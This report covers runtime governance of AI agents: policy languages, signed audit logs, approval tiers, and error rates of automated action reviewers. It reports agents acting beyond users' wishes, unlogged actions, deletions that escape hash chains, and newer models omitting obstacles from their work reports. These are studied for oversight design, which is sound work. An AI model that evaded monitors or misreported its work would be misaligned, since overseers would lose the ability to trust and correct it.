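These responses all concern an action the agent proposes or has just taken. Company rules and laws also create duties that follow from a permitted action, such as telling the head of security after installing software. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) expresses such duties in a policy language based on deontic logic, the logic of what is permitted, forbidden and required. Its rules can be permissions, prohibitions, obligations or dispensations, which waive obligations. In widely used policy languages such as Rego and Cedar, policy authors have to build an obligation from separate rules.

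Their payments example uses all four:

- An agent may not make a high-value payment on its own.
- It may make the payment with approval from a treasury authority that the policy names.
- An approved payment creates a duty to file a report with FinCEN, the US financial crimes agency, within 15 days.
- The agent need not file if the other party belongs to an exempt class.

Another rule gives the approval priority over the prohibition, so the result doesn't depend on the order in which the rules are written. The policy also defines "high-value". Joshi and colleagues hope this will prevent authority creep, in which a company gradually relaxes an agent's limits until the agent has far more power than anyone decided to give it. In their system, someone has to change the policy to raise the limit, and the audit record identifies which version was in force.

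The software always creates the duty, but it can't guarantee that the agent performs it. The prototype registers each duty with a deadline and raises an alert if the deadline passes. By then the report is already late, so a company would want a warning some days earlier. Joshi and colleagues propose treating a signed receipt from the recipient as proof that the agent performed the duty, which is much better than relying on the agent's own statement. Their prototype decides in under 10 milliseconds, but it only simulates credential checks, so they have not shown that it would reject a forged treasury approval.

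### What an auditor can learn from the record

Tallam's reasoning plane produces one evidence record for each decision, and the other four planes add signed reports of what they did. For an $8,200 payment, the record might look like this:

```
authority:    supervisor ($50,000) > planner ($10,000) > executor ($25,000)
decision:     allow payment of $8,200
rules:        payment-limit, new-bank-account
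carried out:  network, identity, endpoint, data
linked to:    plan 114, invoice check 115
seal:         signature, fingerprint of the previous record
```

As with SARC, an auditor can reproduce the decision. But for session rules, the auditor also needs the earlier records, because the formal definition of the record doesn't include the session's history.

The seal reveals both changed and deleted records. Changing a record invalidates its signature. Each record also contains a fingerprint, a short code computed from the previous record's contents, so deleting a record breaks the chain. Deleting the last record doesn't, because no later record contains its fingerprint. An outside party can detect that deletion by regularly copying the newest fingerprint, but records added since the last copy could still be deleted unnoticed.

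If some records are missing, the auditor can use the links to find the gaps and the surviving records to narrow down what could have happened in them. For example, if the plan survives but the linked payment record does not, the executor may have made a payment of at most $10,000. Like SARC's log check, this reasoning assumes that every action left a record.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines what happens without that assumption. In its example, an invented firm claims that a person approved every external email with an attachment that its agent sent in March. One email was confirmed in the agent's own chat window, but the separate server that issues approvals has no record of approving it. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim. For another email, the server's log for that hour is lost, so the auditor can't tell whether it was approved.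 In a third case, the agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway shows four.

To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that no email is missing from the records, and the agent's log can't provide it. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sent only approved emails. In the other, it also sent an unapproved email and never logged it. The log and its signatures are identical in both, so no method that reads only the log can tell the two histories apart.

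Most agents have only a log written by the program that runs them. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that this program was the only writer of the record in all of them. Zhao and colleagues cite a test in which a hash chain over the program's log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the program exposed all 28.

Tallam's design does better because the four planes add their own reports. But to keep decisions fast, the reasoning plane runs next to the agent or inside the same program, which makes its reports less independent. For payments, the manufacturer's bank statement is already an excellent second record. Matching it against the agent's log in both directions would reveal payments that the agent never logged and logged payments that never happened.

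### Four invariants and their tests

Tallam states four invariants, properties that should hold whatever the agent does:

- No plane authorises an action alone. The reasoning plane decides, and every plane involved confirms that it carried out its part.
- The reasoning plane is present at every observable point in the agent's work and can use any of its responses there.
- No agent can do more than its whole chain of delegation allows, and nobody can alter the chain without invalidating a signature.
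- Every decision leaves a record of who acted, with what authority, on what, under which rules and with what result. If some records are missing, the rest still limit what could have happened.

The second is really a demand on the companies that make agent software, because most of it doesn't yet expose all seven points. Tallam uses the structure of the design to argue that the invariants hold, but doesn't formally prove them. Tallam also tested a small implementation of the decision software.

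| Test | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authority matches the intersection of the chain | 5,000 random chains | All correct |
| Attempts to delegate more than the delegator has | 5,000 | All rejected |
| Average time per decision | 20,000 | 5 to 15 microseconds |
| Reconstruction from partial records includes every real action | 1,000 invented workflows | All correct |
| Detecting a deleted record from the chain alone | 2,000 | 88.2% |
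| The same, with a signed copy of the newest fingerprint | 2,000 | 100% |

The delegation results are convincing for the software itself. The timings show that the decision adds almost no delay to an action that typically takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds. But the timings exclude the other four planes, which Tallam only simulated. Issuing a credential takes tens of milliseconds, and a detailed check of data can take seconds.

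The reconstruction test is much weaker. A program that always answered "the agent may have done anything" would pass, because that answer includes every real action. An auditor needs a narrow answer, and Tallam doesn't report how narrow the answers were. By Tallam's definition, the range of possible actions should shrink as more records arrive, yet Tallam reports as a success that it never shrank. Either the wording is a mistake or the test measured something else.

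The 88.2% figure could also mislead because the test deleted one record at random. The chain missed the deletion only when the deleted record was the last one, but an attacker who wanted to hide the latest payment would delete the end of the log. The chain alone would never detect that, so the signed copy is essential.

Nobody has yet connected the design to a working agent and attacked it. Tallam proposes doing so with AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests. The benchmark would also measure how much useful work the controls prevent, which is still unknown for the five-plane design. An agent protected by CaMeL, an earlier defence that also restricts what an agent may do with untrusted data, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

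*Agenra* (2026) takes formal proof a little further, with a policy language whose verified core checks each call against records of earlier calls. Its basic model handles calls one at a time under fixed declarations, so it doesn't cover many agents acting at once.

### Complete records of wrong decisions

Suppose the fake $9,000 invoice comes from a fraudster who has taken over a real supplier's bank account. The chain of authority is valid, the amount is below every limit, the company has paid the account before, and all four planes work as designed. The evidence record is complete and nobody has tampered with it. An auditor who reruns the rules will reach the same decision to pay the fraudster. The auditor can confirm from the record that the system followed its rules on the facts it had, but not that the company owed the money.

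The rules may also misstate the law. In the policy by Joshi and colleagues, every approved high-value payment creates a duty to file a currency transaction report unless the other party is exempt. US law requires these reports for cash transactions above $10,000, not for ordinary bank transfers. The software would still create the duty for such a transfer, track the deadline and accurately record a report that the law doesn't require.

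A record of human approval has the same limitation because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, it doesn't show what the person understood. More detailed logging would help investigators somewhat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Those logs might show which email led the agent to pay, but not whether the email was honest. To find out, someone at the manufacturer would have to sample paid invoices each month and check with the suppliers and the warehouse that the goods were real.

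## Approval requests in cloud platforms and coding agents

The manufacturer can build its payment gate with existing tools instead of starting from a research prototype. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes recommended practices for agents, called the Agentic AI Lens, and offers services that implement them. Microsoft offers a free toolkit that does a similar job. Neither company reports how people respond to the approval requests, so the evidence comes mostly from coding agents.

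### Amazon's three tiers

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts an agent's actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent takes them on its own. Notify actions are medium-risk and also proceed without approval, but an operator is notified. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and require a person's explicit approval before they proceed.

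The company writes these tiers as rules in the policy language Cedar, and a gateway applies them before the agent's action can run. In Cedar, a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. In an AWS example, an agent renews claims for SNAP, the US food-aid programme. One rule lets the agent approve a routine renewal if the claimant's income hasn't changed and the model's confidence score is at least 92%. Another forbids approval whenever income has changed, so those cases go to a caseworker even if someone later adds a rule permitting approval. The 92% threshold is less reliable than the income rule, because the agency would have to check how often the model is right at that score.

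An automatic filter first removes outputs that break the company's policies, so reviewers see only the ambiguous ones. This saves them time, but someone should still check what the filter removes. If it wrongly stopped one supplier's invoices, that supplier could go unpaid for weeks.

AWS's companion security guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends that fixed code assign the risk level, since a language model that reads the same emails as the agent could be misled by the same malicious content.

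A review request should include the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact, and what the agent has done so far. AWS recommends storing all this before notifying the reviewer and showing it where the reviewer responds. Of these items, the agent's reasoning is the one to treat with suspicion. An agent that has believed a fraudster's email will fluently explain why the new bank account is genuine, so the payments supervisor should see the account's history before the agent's reasoning.

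### Six actions of the payment agent

Here is one way to sort the supplier-payment agent's work into the tiers.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to its purchase order | Nothing to undo | Autonomous |
| Put a disputed invoice on hold | Yes | Autonomous |
| Schedule $3,000 to a known account for Friday | Until Friday's bank run | Notify |
| Email a supplier for a missing order number | No | Notify |
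| Send $48,000 to a known account today | No | Approve |
| Send any amount to a new account | No | Approve |

The $48,000 payment to a known account is a hard case. The finance director allowed the agent to pay up to $50,000 without asking, but AWS's definition and a strict reading of IMDA's framework would both require approval for every payment because payments are hard to reverse.

The company can avoid this by limiting the agent to scheduling payments for a daily bank run. Anyone with authority can then cancel a payment until the run starts. Small payments would fit the notify tier, provided the supervisor gets one list before the run instead of 200 separate messages. Large payments would still need approval because of their impact. The company would have to decide what counts as large, and the director's $50,000 looks too high.

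Emails are irreversible too. Notification is enough if the agent can only fill in a template that asks for an order number. Free text should wait for approval because it could leak another supplier's prices. Putting invoices on hold can also do harm, since an agent that wrongly held every invoice from the only maker of a part could stop the production line. Requiring approval after, say, five holds a day would limit the damage.

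Changing a supplier's bank details, which the agent should never be able to do, fits none of the tiers.

AWS's security guidance is stricter than its three tiers. Its baseline lets only read-only operations run without approval. Even a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and financial transactions, deletions and outside messages need stricter approval. Under this baseline, a person would have to approve every hold and every scheduled payment. A company can't fully follow both the guidance and the three tiers. For accounts payable, the tiers seem better, because the stricter baseline would probably lead to the rubber-stamping that the same guidance warns about.

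The security guidance eases the load on reviewers somewhat by allowing standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that match it go ahead. AWS says these should be narrow and easy to revoke, and should not cover the riskiest actions unless someone reconfirms them regularly. For example, a reviewer could approve "Pay this electricity company's monthly bill, up to $6,000, to this account", but "Pay any utility bill" would be too broad.

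### When nobody answers

If nobody answers in time, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action, as SARC does. AWS doesn't say how long to wait. If the agent proposes a payment at 10 a.m., the company might give the supervisor until 1 p.m. and a deputy until 3 p.m. If neither answers, the payment misses the 4 p.m. bank run and waits until the next day. The deputy must have the same authority over payments and the same file of supplier phone numbers, or the second review will be weaker than the first.

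AWS also asks for a log entry for every decision, with the reviewer's identity, the reason, and the times of the notification and the answer. The gap between those times shows roughly how long a request waited, though the reviewer may have spent most of it on other work. Recording when the reviewer opened the case would give a much better estimate of reading time. AWS recommends monitoring queue length and looking for patterns that suggest fatigue.

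### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software on 2 April 2026. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes a policy engine that intercepts each action before it runs and nearly always decides in under a tenth of a millisecond. The engine accepts rules in Cedar and two other formats, and it works with agents built with software from many companies.

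Its approval tutorials use three outcomes: allow, deny and escalate. The bank-details case clearly fits one of these, but none matches AWS's notify tier. In Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, the sample agent may search documents freely, may never delete a database, and must ask before it transfers funds or sends an email. For critical actions, a company can require several reviewers to agree, such as two out of three.

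In Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows*, reviewers have five minutes by default before the software denies the action. It also denies the action if the approval service fails or none is connected. These are sound defaults, but the payments supervisor could hardly look up a supplier's number, reach the right person and confirm a change of bank in five minutes, so the company would have to extend the limit. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's community blog, gives an example with a 30-minute limit and two approvals for deleting records.

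The tutorial's sample message to reviewers is much weaker. It includes the name of the rule, the type of action, the approvers and the time, but not the amount, payee or reason. A supervisor who received it would know only that some agent wanted to make a transfer. Developers who copy the sample for real payments should add the missing details.

A more serious weakness is that the engine allows an action by default if no rule matches it, according to Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine*. A rule that requires approval for "transfer" would not stop a tool whose action type was "pay_supplier". The toolkit would let that payment through if no other rule covered it, even though it blocks a payment when the reviewer is missing. The manufacturer should change the default to "deny" before connecting an agent to its bank.

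The toolkit can also restrict an agent automatically. It gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000, starts new agents with read-only access, and cuts an agent's powers when more than 1% of its actions violate policy. This would catch an agent that repeatedly violates policy, but not one that pays convincing fake invoices.

### What users of coding agents approve

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code originally required approval for both, and Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of the requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%.

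For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Developers who carefully checked the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Of those who reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A command can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code cannot replace reviewing the agent's actions. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

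Others have stopped the requests from appearing. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the action had gone through on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. (A few cases had both problems.)

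Experienced users rely more on automatic approval. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

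Most interruptions seem to have little to do with safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Interrupting an agent also works only if there is time to intervene. A programmer can stop a long edit halfway and restore the files, but a supervisor who watches an agent send a bank transfer will usually be too late to stop it.

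### Automatic reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic now let a language model answer most of these requests. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit a project's files but can't reach the network. When Codex requests permission to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that this changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox or its limits.

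*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A user can override a refusal, but OpenAI limits the override to one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it.

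Anthropic's auto mode lets Claude Code read files and edit the project without review, since the user can restore earlier versions. Most other actions, including shell commands and web access, go to a reviewing model unless a narrow rule already allows them. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the proposed action. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve the action, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. This reduces the danger that AWS describes, though AWS would still want fixed code to make the final decision.

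The review has two stages. A quick first check wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second check then reconsiders the flagged actions. The second check cuts false alarms to 0.4% but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first had caught. On a set of real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. The agent is told why an action was refused, so it usually needs only one retry after a false alarm. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

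The table gives the published error rates. A false alarm is a harmless action that the reviewer refuses, and a miss is a dangerous action that it allows.

| Reviewer and date | Test | Sample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026, first version | False alarms on employees' real actions | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, 2026, first version | Misses on real actions beyond the user's wishes | 52 | 17% |
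| Anthropic, 2026, first version | Misses on artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Misses on planted dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | False alarms on requests that users approved | Not given | 0.9% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Misses on artificial actions beyond the user's wishes | Not given | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Misses on artificial attacks of three kinds | Not given | 0.7% |

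The companies used different tests, so the table can't show whose reviewer is better. The 17% miss rate is the most realistic, but it comes from only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. OpenAI's 0.7% covers only the most serious kinds of attack. The miss rate was 9.8% when data tampering and destructive deletion were included, though OpenAI considers most of the extra misses minor.

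OpenAI's false-alarm rate counts a refusal as a mistake if the user had approved the action. But if users approve without reading, some of those refusals were correct.

In Anthropic's trial, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, while the human testers blocked 143. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their answers to the automatic check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few requests a day might do better, but the trial didn't test that.

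Anthropic's other evidence is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve manually may be working on riskier systems. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its models through malicious content succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded with no approval checks, so the result is mostly due to the models rather than auto mode. Simon Willison, an independent blogger who covers AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but wants more independent confirmation of the security results.

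OpenAI and Anthropic did not wait for that. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan by November 2026. However, OpenAI doesn't expect its reviewer to guarantee security or to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A large supplier payment belongs in the same category.

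### Harmless requests or inattentive people

An approval rate of 97% could mean that nearly all requests are harmless or that people have stopped reading them. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous. Careful users who refuse every dangerous request, and 2% of the harmless ones because they would prefer another approach, refuse about 3% in total. Careless users who approve 86.4% of the dangerous requests and refuse 2.9% of the harmless ones also refuse about 3% in total.

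Most requests probably are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99% of the requests in the illustration, and boredom can't explain that. But the planted commands are direct evidence that people also miss dangerous requests. Both explanations for the high approval rate therefore seem true, and the rate is reassuring only about ordinary requests.

Fatigue can't be the whole problem, though, because the testers missed most of the planted commands even early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared about a project that wasn't theirs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most approval requests in commercial products show only the command, on a single line. Sending fewer requests would reduce fatigue, but it wouldn't help reviewers understand the commands.

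Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual requests, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. They may well, since plans are written in ordinary language. But users can also reject a plan because they want a different design, so the gap doesn't show how many dangerous commands they missed.

To separate the two explanations, a company needs to know how many of the approved requests were dangerous. It could have an independent expert judge a random sample without seeing the original answers. If 1% of approvals were dangerous, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The company could also plant dangerous requests to measure how many reviewers catch, and place similar ones at the start and end of a shift to see how much of the problem is fatigue. IMDA suggests tracking answer times,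 which would be more informative if the company compared those for routine invoices with those for new bank accounts.

Without such data, a company shouldn't turn past approvals into new permissions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. Even if the payments supervisor has approved 200 changes to suppliers' bank accounts in a row, the company shouldn't let the agent handle the next one alone until it knows how many of those suppliers the supervisor phoned.

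## Amazon's sanctions screening: people see only the unresolved cases

Amazon lets AI agents close sanctions cases without human approval when their confidence in the answer is high enough. Governments publish lists of people and organisations that businesses may not deal with, and a company that deals with them can face heavy penalties. Amazon described how it checks its customers against these lists in *How Amazon uses AI agents to support compliance screening* (2025), a November post on the AWS Machine Learning Blog. The system, Amazon Compliance Screening, covers more than 160 businesses and about 2 billion transactions a day.

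Amazon says thousands of specialists review and investigate flagged transactions. A manual review can take days, during which a customer's order or account may be on hold. Amazon therefore wants people to see only the cases its software can't resolve.

### Three tiers

A screening engine first compares each name and address with the lists. It uses fuzzy matching, which tolerates differences in spelling, and embeddings, which represent each name as a series of numbers so that software can measure how similar two names are. Amazon tunes the engine to miss as few real matches as possible, even though this produces many false alarms. In the second tier, conventional machine-learning models discard the weak matches. Each remaining match becomes a case that the third tier, a team of AI agents, investigates and decides.

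If the engine misses a listed customer, or the filter discards a real match, there is no case for the agents or anyone else to investigate. According to OFAC (2020), the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, Amazon accepted orders between 2011 and 2018 that its earlier screening software should have stopped. For example, the software missed an address in "Yalta, Krimea" because it recognised neither the Crimean city nor the variant spelling of Crimea. In several hundred instances it also failed to flag listed people whose names and addresses were spelled correctly.

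Most of the orders were for low-value goods, about $269,000 in total, and Amazon reported the failures itself. It settled for $134,523, although the maximum penalty was more than $1 billion. The AI agents came later and wouldn't have helped, because these orders would never have reached them.

Amazon has not published how many real matches the engine and the filter miss. If each missed 1%, the whole system would catch at most about 98%, even if the agents made no mistakes.

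### One possible match

Suppose a new seller registers as Hernandez Abel, and a sanctions list includes an Abel Hernandez, Jr. (The names are Amazon's example, but the rest of the case is invented.) The names are similar enough to pass the filter, so the system opens a case. Several specialised agents then work on it.

1. The entity type agent establishes whether the seller is a person or an organisation. It looks in Amazon's own records first and otherwise relies on clues in the name, such as "LLC" or "Ministry".
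2. The name agent recognises that the two names may belong to the same man, with the order reversed and the suffix missing. It also handles nicknames, maiden names and names in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese or Cyrillic script.
3. The address agent compares the seller's address with the listed one, using a maps tool that can standardise addresses and measure the distance between them.
4. The customer information agent examines what the seller has supplied, such as a passport or a business registration.
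5. The recommendation agent weighs the four sets of findings, decides whether the match is real, states how confident it is, and writes a summary with its reasons.

The agents can also use a tool that gathers Amazon's records on the customer and another that searches public sources such as company registers. In this case, the passport shows that the seller was born in 1991. The listed man was born in 1958, and their addresses are on different continents. The recommendation agent concludes with 98% confidence that they are different people, and the system closes the case without the seller knowing about it.

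An orchestration agent coordinates the work by following a fixed graph that specifies which agents must finish before others can start. The entity type agent always runs before the name agent, and the recommendation agent can't start until the other four have finished.

Amazon made the agents run the checks in a fixed order because early versions skipped the address check as unnecessary when two names did not look very similar. But an address is especially useful when the names differ, because it is the evidence most likely to correct a mistaken first impression. For example, a sanctioned trader who registers under an unfamiliar transliteration of his name may still ship from the same warehouse.

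Amazon still lets the model choose how to compare names, because fixed rules couldn't cover every way of writing an Arabic name in English. Ordinary code determines which checks are required, and the model interprets the results. This division seems sensible, and it resembles SARC's principle that a hard constraint must not exist only in a prompt.

The agents also follow written investigation procedures, which Amazon's compliance staff spent considerable time preparing. If a procedure is wrong, every agent that follows it will repeat the mistake, perhaps thousands of times before anyone notices. Amazon introduced the agents gradually, testing the name agent before adding the others, which made faults easier to locate.

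### When a case reaches a person

A case goes to a human investigator if the agents' confidence falls below a threshold or if they can't reach a conclusion because the evidence is insufficient. Amazon also mentions exceptional circumstances that its standard procedures don't cover. The table shows how the seller's case might end with different evidence and a threshold of 90%. That figure is invented because Amazon has not published its own.

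| Evidence | Agents' conclusion | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Different birth dates, distant addresses | Different people, 98% confident | Software |
| Same birth year, different countries | Different people, 70% confident | Investigator |
| Unreadable passport, no address on the list | None | Investigator |
| Same birth date, same address | Same person, 99% confident | Software |

The last row follows from Amazon's statement that people are needed only when the agents can't reach a conclusive answer. A confident match would apparently need no human approval either, so a false match could block an innocent seller.

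The evidence condition is easier to make reliable than the confidence threshold. Ordinary code could keep a case open unless it has, for instance, a readable birth date or a company registration number. Confidence is a model's estimate of whether its own answer is right. Amazon doesn't explain how its agents calculate it, or whether low confidence from one agent is enough to escalate a case.

Amazon also doesn't make clear how many cases reach people. It describes human involvement as "rare", but reports that the agents automate decisions for "over 60% of our volume". That volume can hardly be all 2 billion daily transactions, because people would then have to decide up to 800 million a day. If it means the cases that reach the agents, people may still decide almost 40% of them, which is not rare. Or Amazon may not yet have given the agents every type of case, and the agents may have escalated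 few of those they received.

The share of cases that people decide has a large effect on staffing. If there were 20,000 cases a day and each review took twenty minutes, Amazon would need about 330 reviewers working eight-hour days to decide 40% of the cases, but only about 17 to decide 2%.

The workload also varies. Sanctions lists change daily, and Amazon says the number of cases rises sharply when they do. It runs the agents on a computing service that expands automatically to meet demand, but the number of trained investigators stays the same. During a rush, holding cases longer would be safer than lowering the confidence threshold to clear them faster, even though some innocent customers would have to wait.

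Unlike Amazon, the payments company Stripe kept human experts in control of the final decisions in its compliance reviews, according to *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance* (Phillippi and Cui, 2026).

### What the accuracy figures can mean

Amazon reports that its agents achieve 96% accuracy, 96% precision and 100% recall on historical decisions. Accuracy is the share of all cases labeled correctly, precision is the share of cases labeled positive that are positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that the system finds. The combination of these figures is puzzling, though each sounds good on its own.

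Suppose all three describe the same cases, sorted into two classes. With perfect recall, the system misses no positives, so every error is a negative case that it labelled positive. According to the accuracy figure, these errors make up 4% of all cases. According to the precision figure, they make up 4% of the cases labelled positive. Both can be true only if the system labelled every case positive:

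share labelled positive = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − precision) = 4% / 4% = 100%

A program that ignored the evidence and always answered "positive" would get exactly these scores if 96% of the test cases were positive.

Amazon presumably rounded its figures, so the true position is probably less extreme. Accuracy could be as high as 96.5%, precision as low as 95.5% and recall as low as 99.5%. This combination allows the smallest possible share of positives, p, among the past decisions. The errors are then 3.5% of all cases and consist of false alarms and missed positives:

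0.035 = p × (0.995 × 0.045 / 0.955 + 0.005), so p ≈ 0.67

So even allowing for rounding, at least about two thirds of the cases must have been positive in the historical record, and the system must have labelled about 70% positive. Here is one set of 1,000 cases that fits all three published figures.

| | Positive in the record | Negative in the record |
|---|---|---|
| System labels positive | 800 | 36 |
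| System labels negative | 0 | 164 |

The meaning of these numbers depends on which class Amazon counted as positive. If "positive" means a real match, the system erred on the side of caution, catching all 800 sanctioned parties and wrongly flagging 36 customers. Amazon probably uses the term this way, since in compliance work "100% recall" normally suggests that nobody on a list got through.

But most cases probably aren't real matches, because Amazon tunes the screening engine to raise many false alarms, and the filter would have to remove nearly all of them for real matches to be the majority. Amazon may instead have added extra real matches to the test. This is a reasonable way to test for something rare, but the precision figure would then be a poor guide to everyday work. In the table, the system wrongly flags 36 of the 200 harmless cases, or 18%. At that rate, if only 10 in every 1,000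 live cases were real matches, it would flag those 10 along with about 178 harmless ones, and its precision would fall from 96% to about 5%.

The other reading is worse. The recommendation agent sorts cases into "true positives" and "false positives", where a false positive is a harmless match. Harmless matches are probably the larger group, so Amazon might have measured how well the agents identify them. In that case, the system cleared 36 of the 200 sanctioned parties in the test, or 18%. The exact percentage depends on how the scores were rounded, but the system always gets at least about one in ten cases in the smaller group wrong.

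Averaging the scores for the two classes doesn't explain the discrepancy, because an average recall of almost 100% would require almost no errors in either class, and accuracy would then be close to 100% too. The three figures may come from different sets of cases, or Amazon may have counted some escalations as errors. Amazon also doesn't say whether the test included cases that the agents would normally have escalated. It published neither a definition of "positive" nor the counts of true and false positives and negatives, which together would answer most of these questions.

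### Past decisions as the answer key

Amazon scored the agents against historical decisions, presumably made by its human investigators. If an investigator wrongly cleared a sanctioned customer and the agents do the same, their error counts as a correct decision.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 past cases were real matches, and the investigators caught 16 of them. Agents that copied every human decision would score 100% on recall and precision, although they would catch only 80% of the real matches. Agents that caught all 20 would still score 100% on recall, but their precision would fall to 80% because the four extra matches would count as false alarms.

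This makes it hard to interpret Amazon's statement that the agents outperform humans. A test that counts the human answer as correct can't show that an agent's different answer was better. Amazon could have asked a panel of experts to decide the same cases without seeing either answer, but it doesn't describe such a comparison.

The historical record also has gaps, because people reviewed only what the old software flagged. Listed customers that the software missed would be absent from the record unless Amazon added them later, so high recall on this record would not show that the current system can find such customers.

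The agents may also have had access to some of the answers, because their data tool retrieves "historical compliance data" along with customer records. If Amazon tested the agents on an old case without hiding the original decision, they could have found that decision and repeated it. Amazon may well have prevented this, but anyone copying the test should make sure to hide the old decisions.

### Confident mistakes

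Suppose that Hernandez Abel really is the sanctioned man and has registered with a forged passport. The customer information agent reads the false birth date, and the address agent finds nothing suspicious about the flat he has rented. The recommendation agent clears him with 98% confidence. Neither condition for human review applies, because the evidence appears complete and confidence is high.

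The four investigating agents offer limited protection against this kind of mistake. They examine different parts of the case, but some of their information comes from the same records. If those records already contain a false document, several agents can reach the same wrong conclusion from it.

Exception review therefore depends on whether the agents' confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often they are right. Suppose the agents close 620 of 1,000 cases with an average confidence of 97%. If their confidence is calibrated, about 19 of those decisions are wrong. If they are right only 90% of the time, 62 are wrong. Investigators receive the same 380 cases either way, so they can't detect the extra errors from their queue.

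Amazon has not published a comparison of its agents' confidence with their results, so its threshold has the same weakness as the 92% cut-off in AWS's food-aid example.

Raising the threshold helps only with mistakes in decisions where the agents are less confident. If Amazon raised it from 90% to 95%, investigators would receive more cases, but not the one with the forged passport. They would receive that case only if the threshold exceeded 98%, and people might then be reviewing most of the queue again.

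The escalated cases can't reveal the problem either. Amazon could measure how accurate the agents are when they are unsure by comparing their tentative answers with the investigators' decisions, but it would learn very little about their accuracy when they are sure.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

An agent may also appear certain because its report omits a problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and they performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI says extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions.

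OpenAI's finding shows that a newer model isn't necessarily better at reporting what went wrong, so a company that replaces the model in a working system should test its reporting again. The finding isn't direct evidence of Amazon's error rate, because Amazon doesn't name the models behind its agents and OpenAI's tests did not involve sanctions screening.

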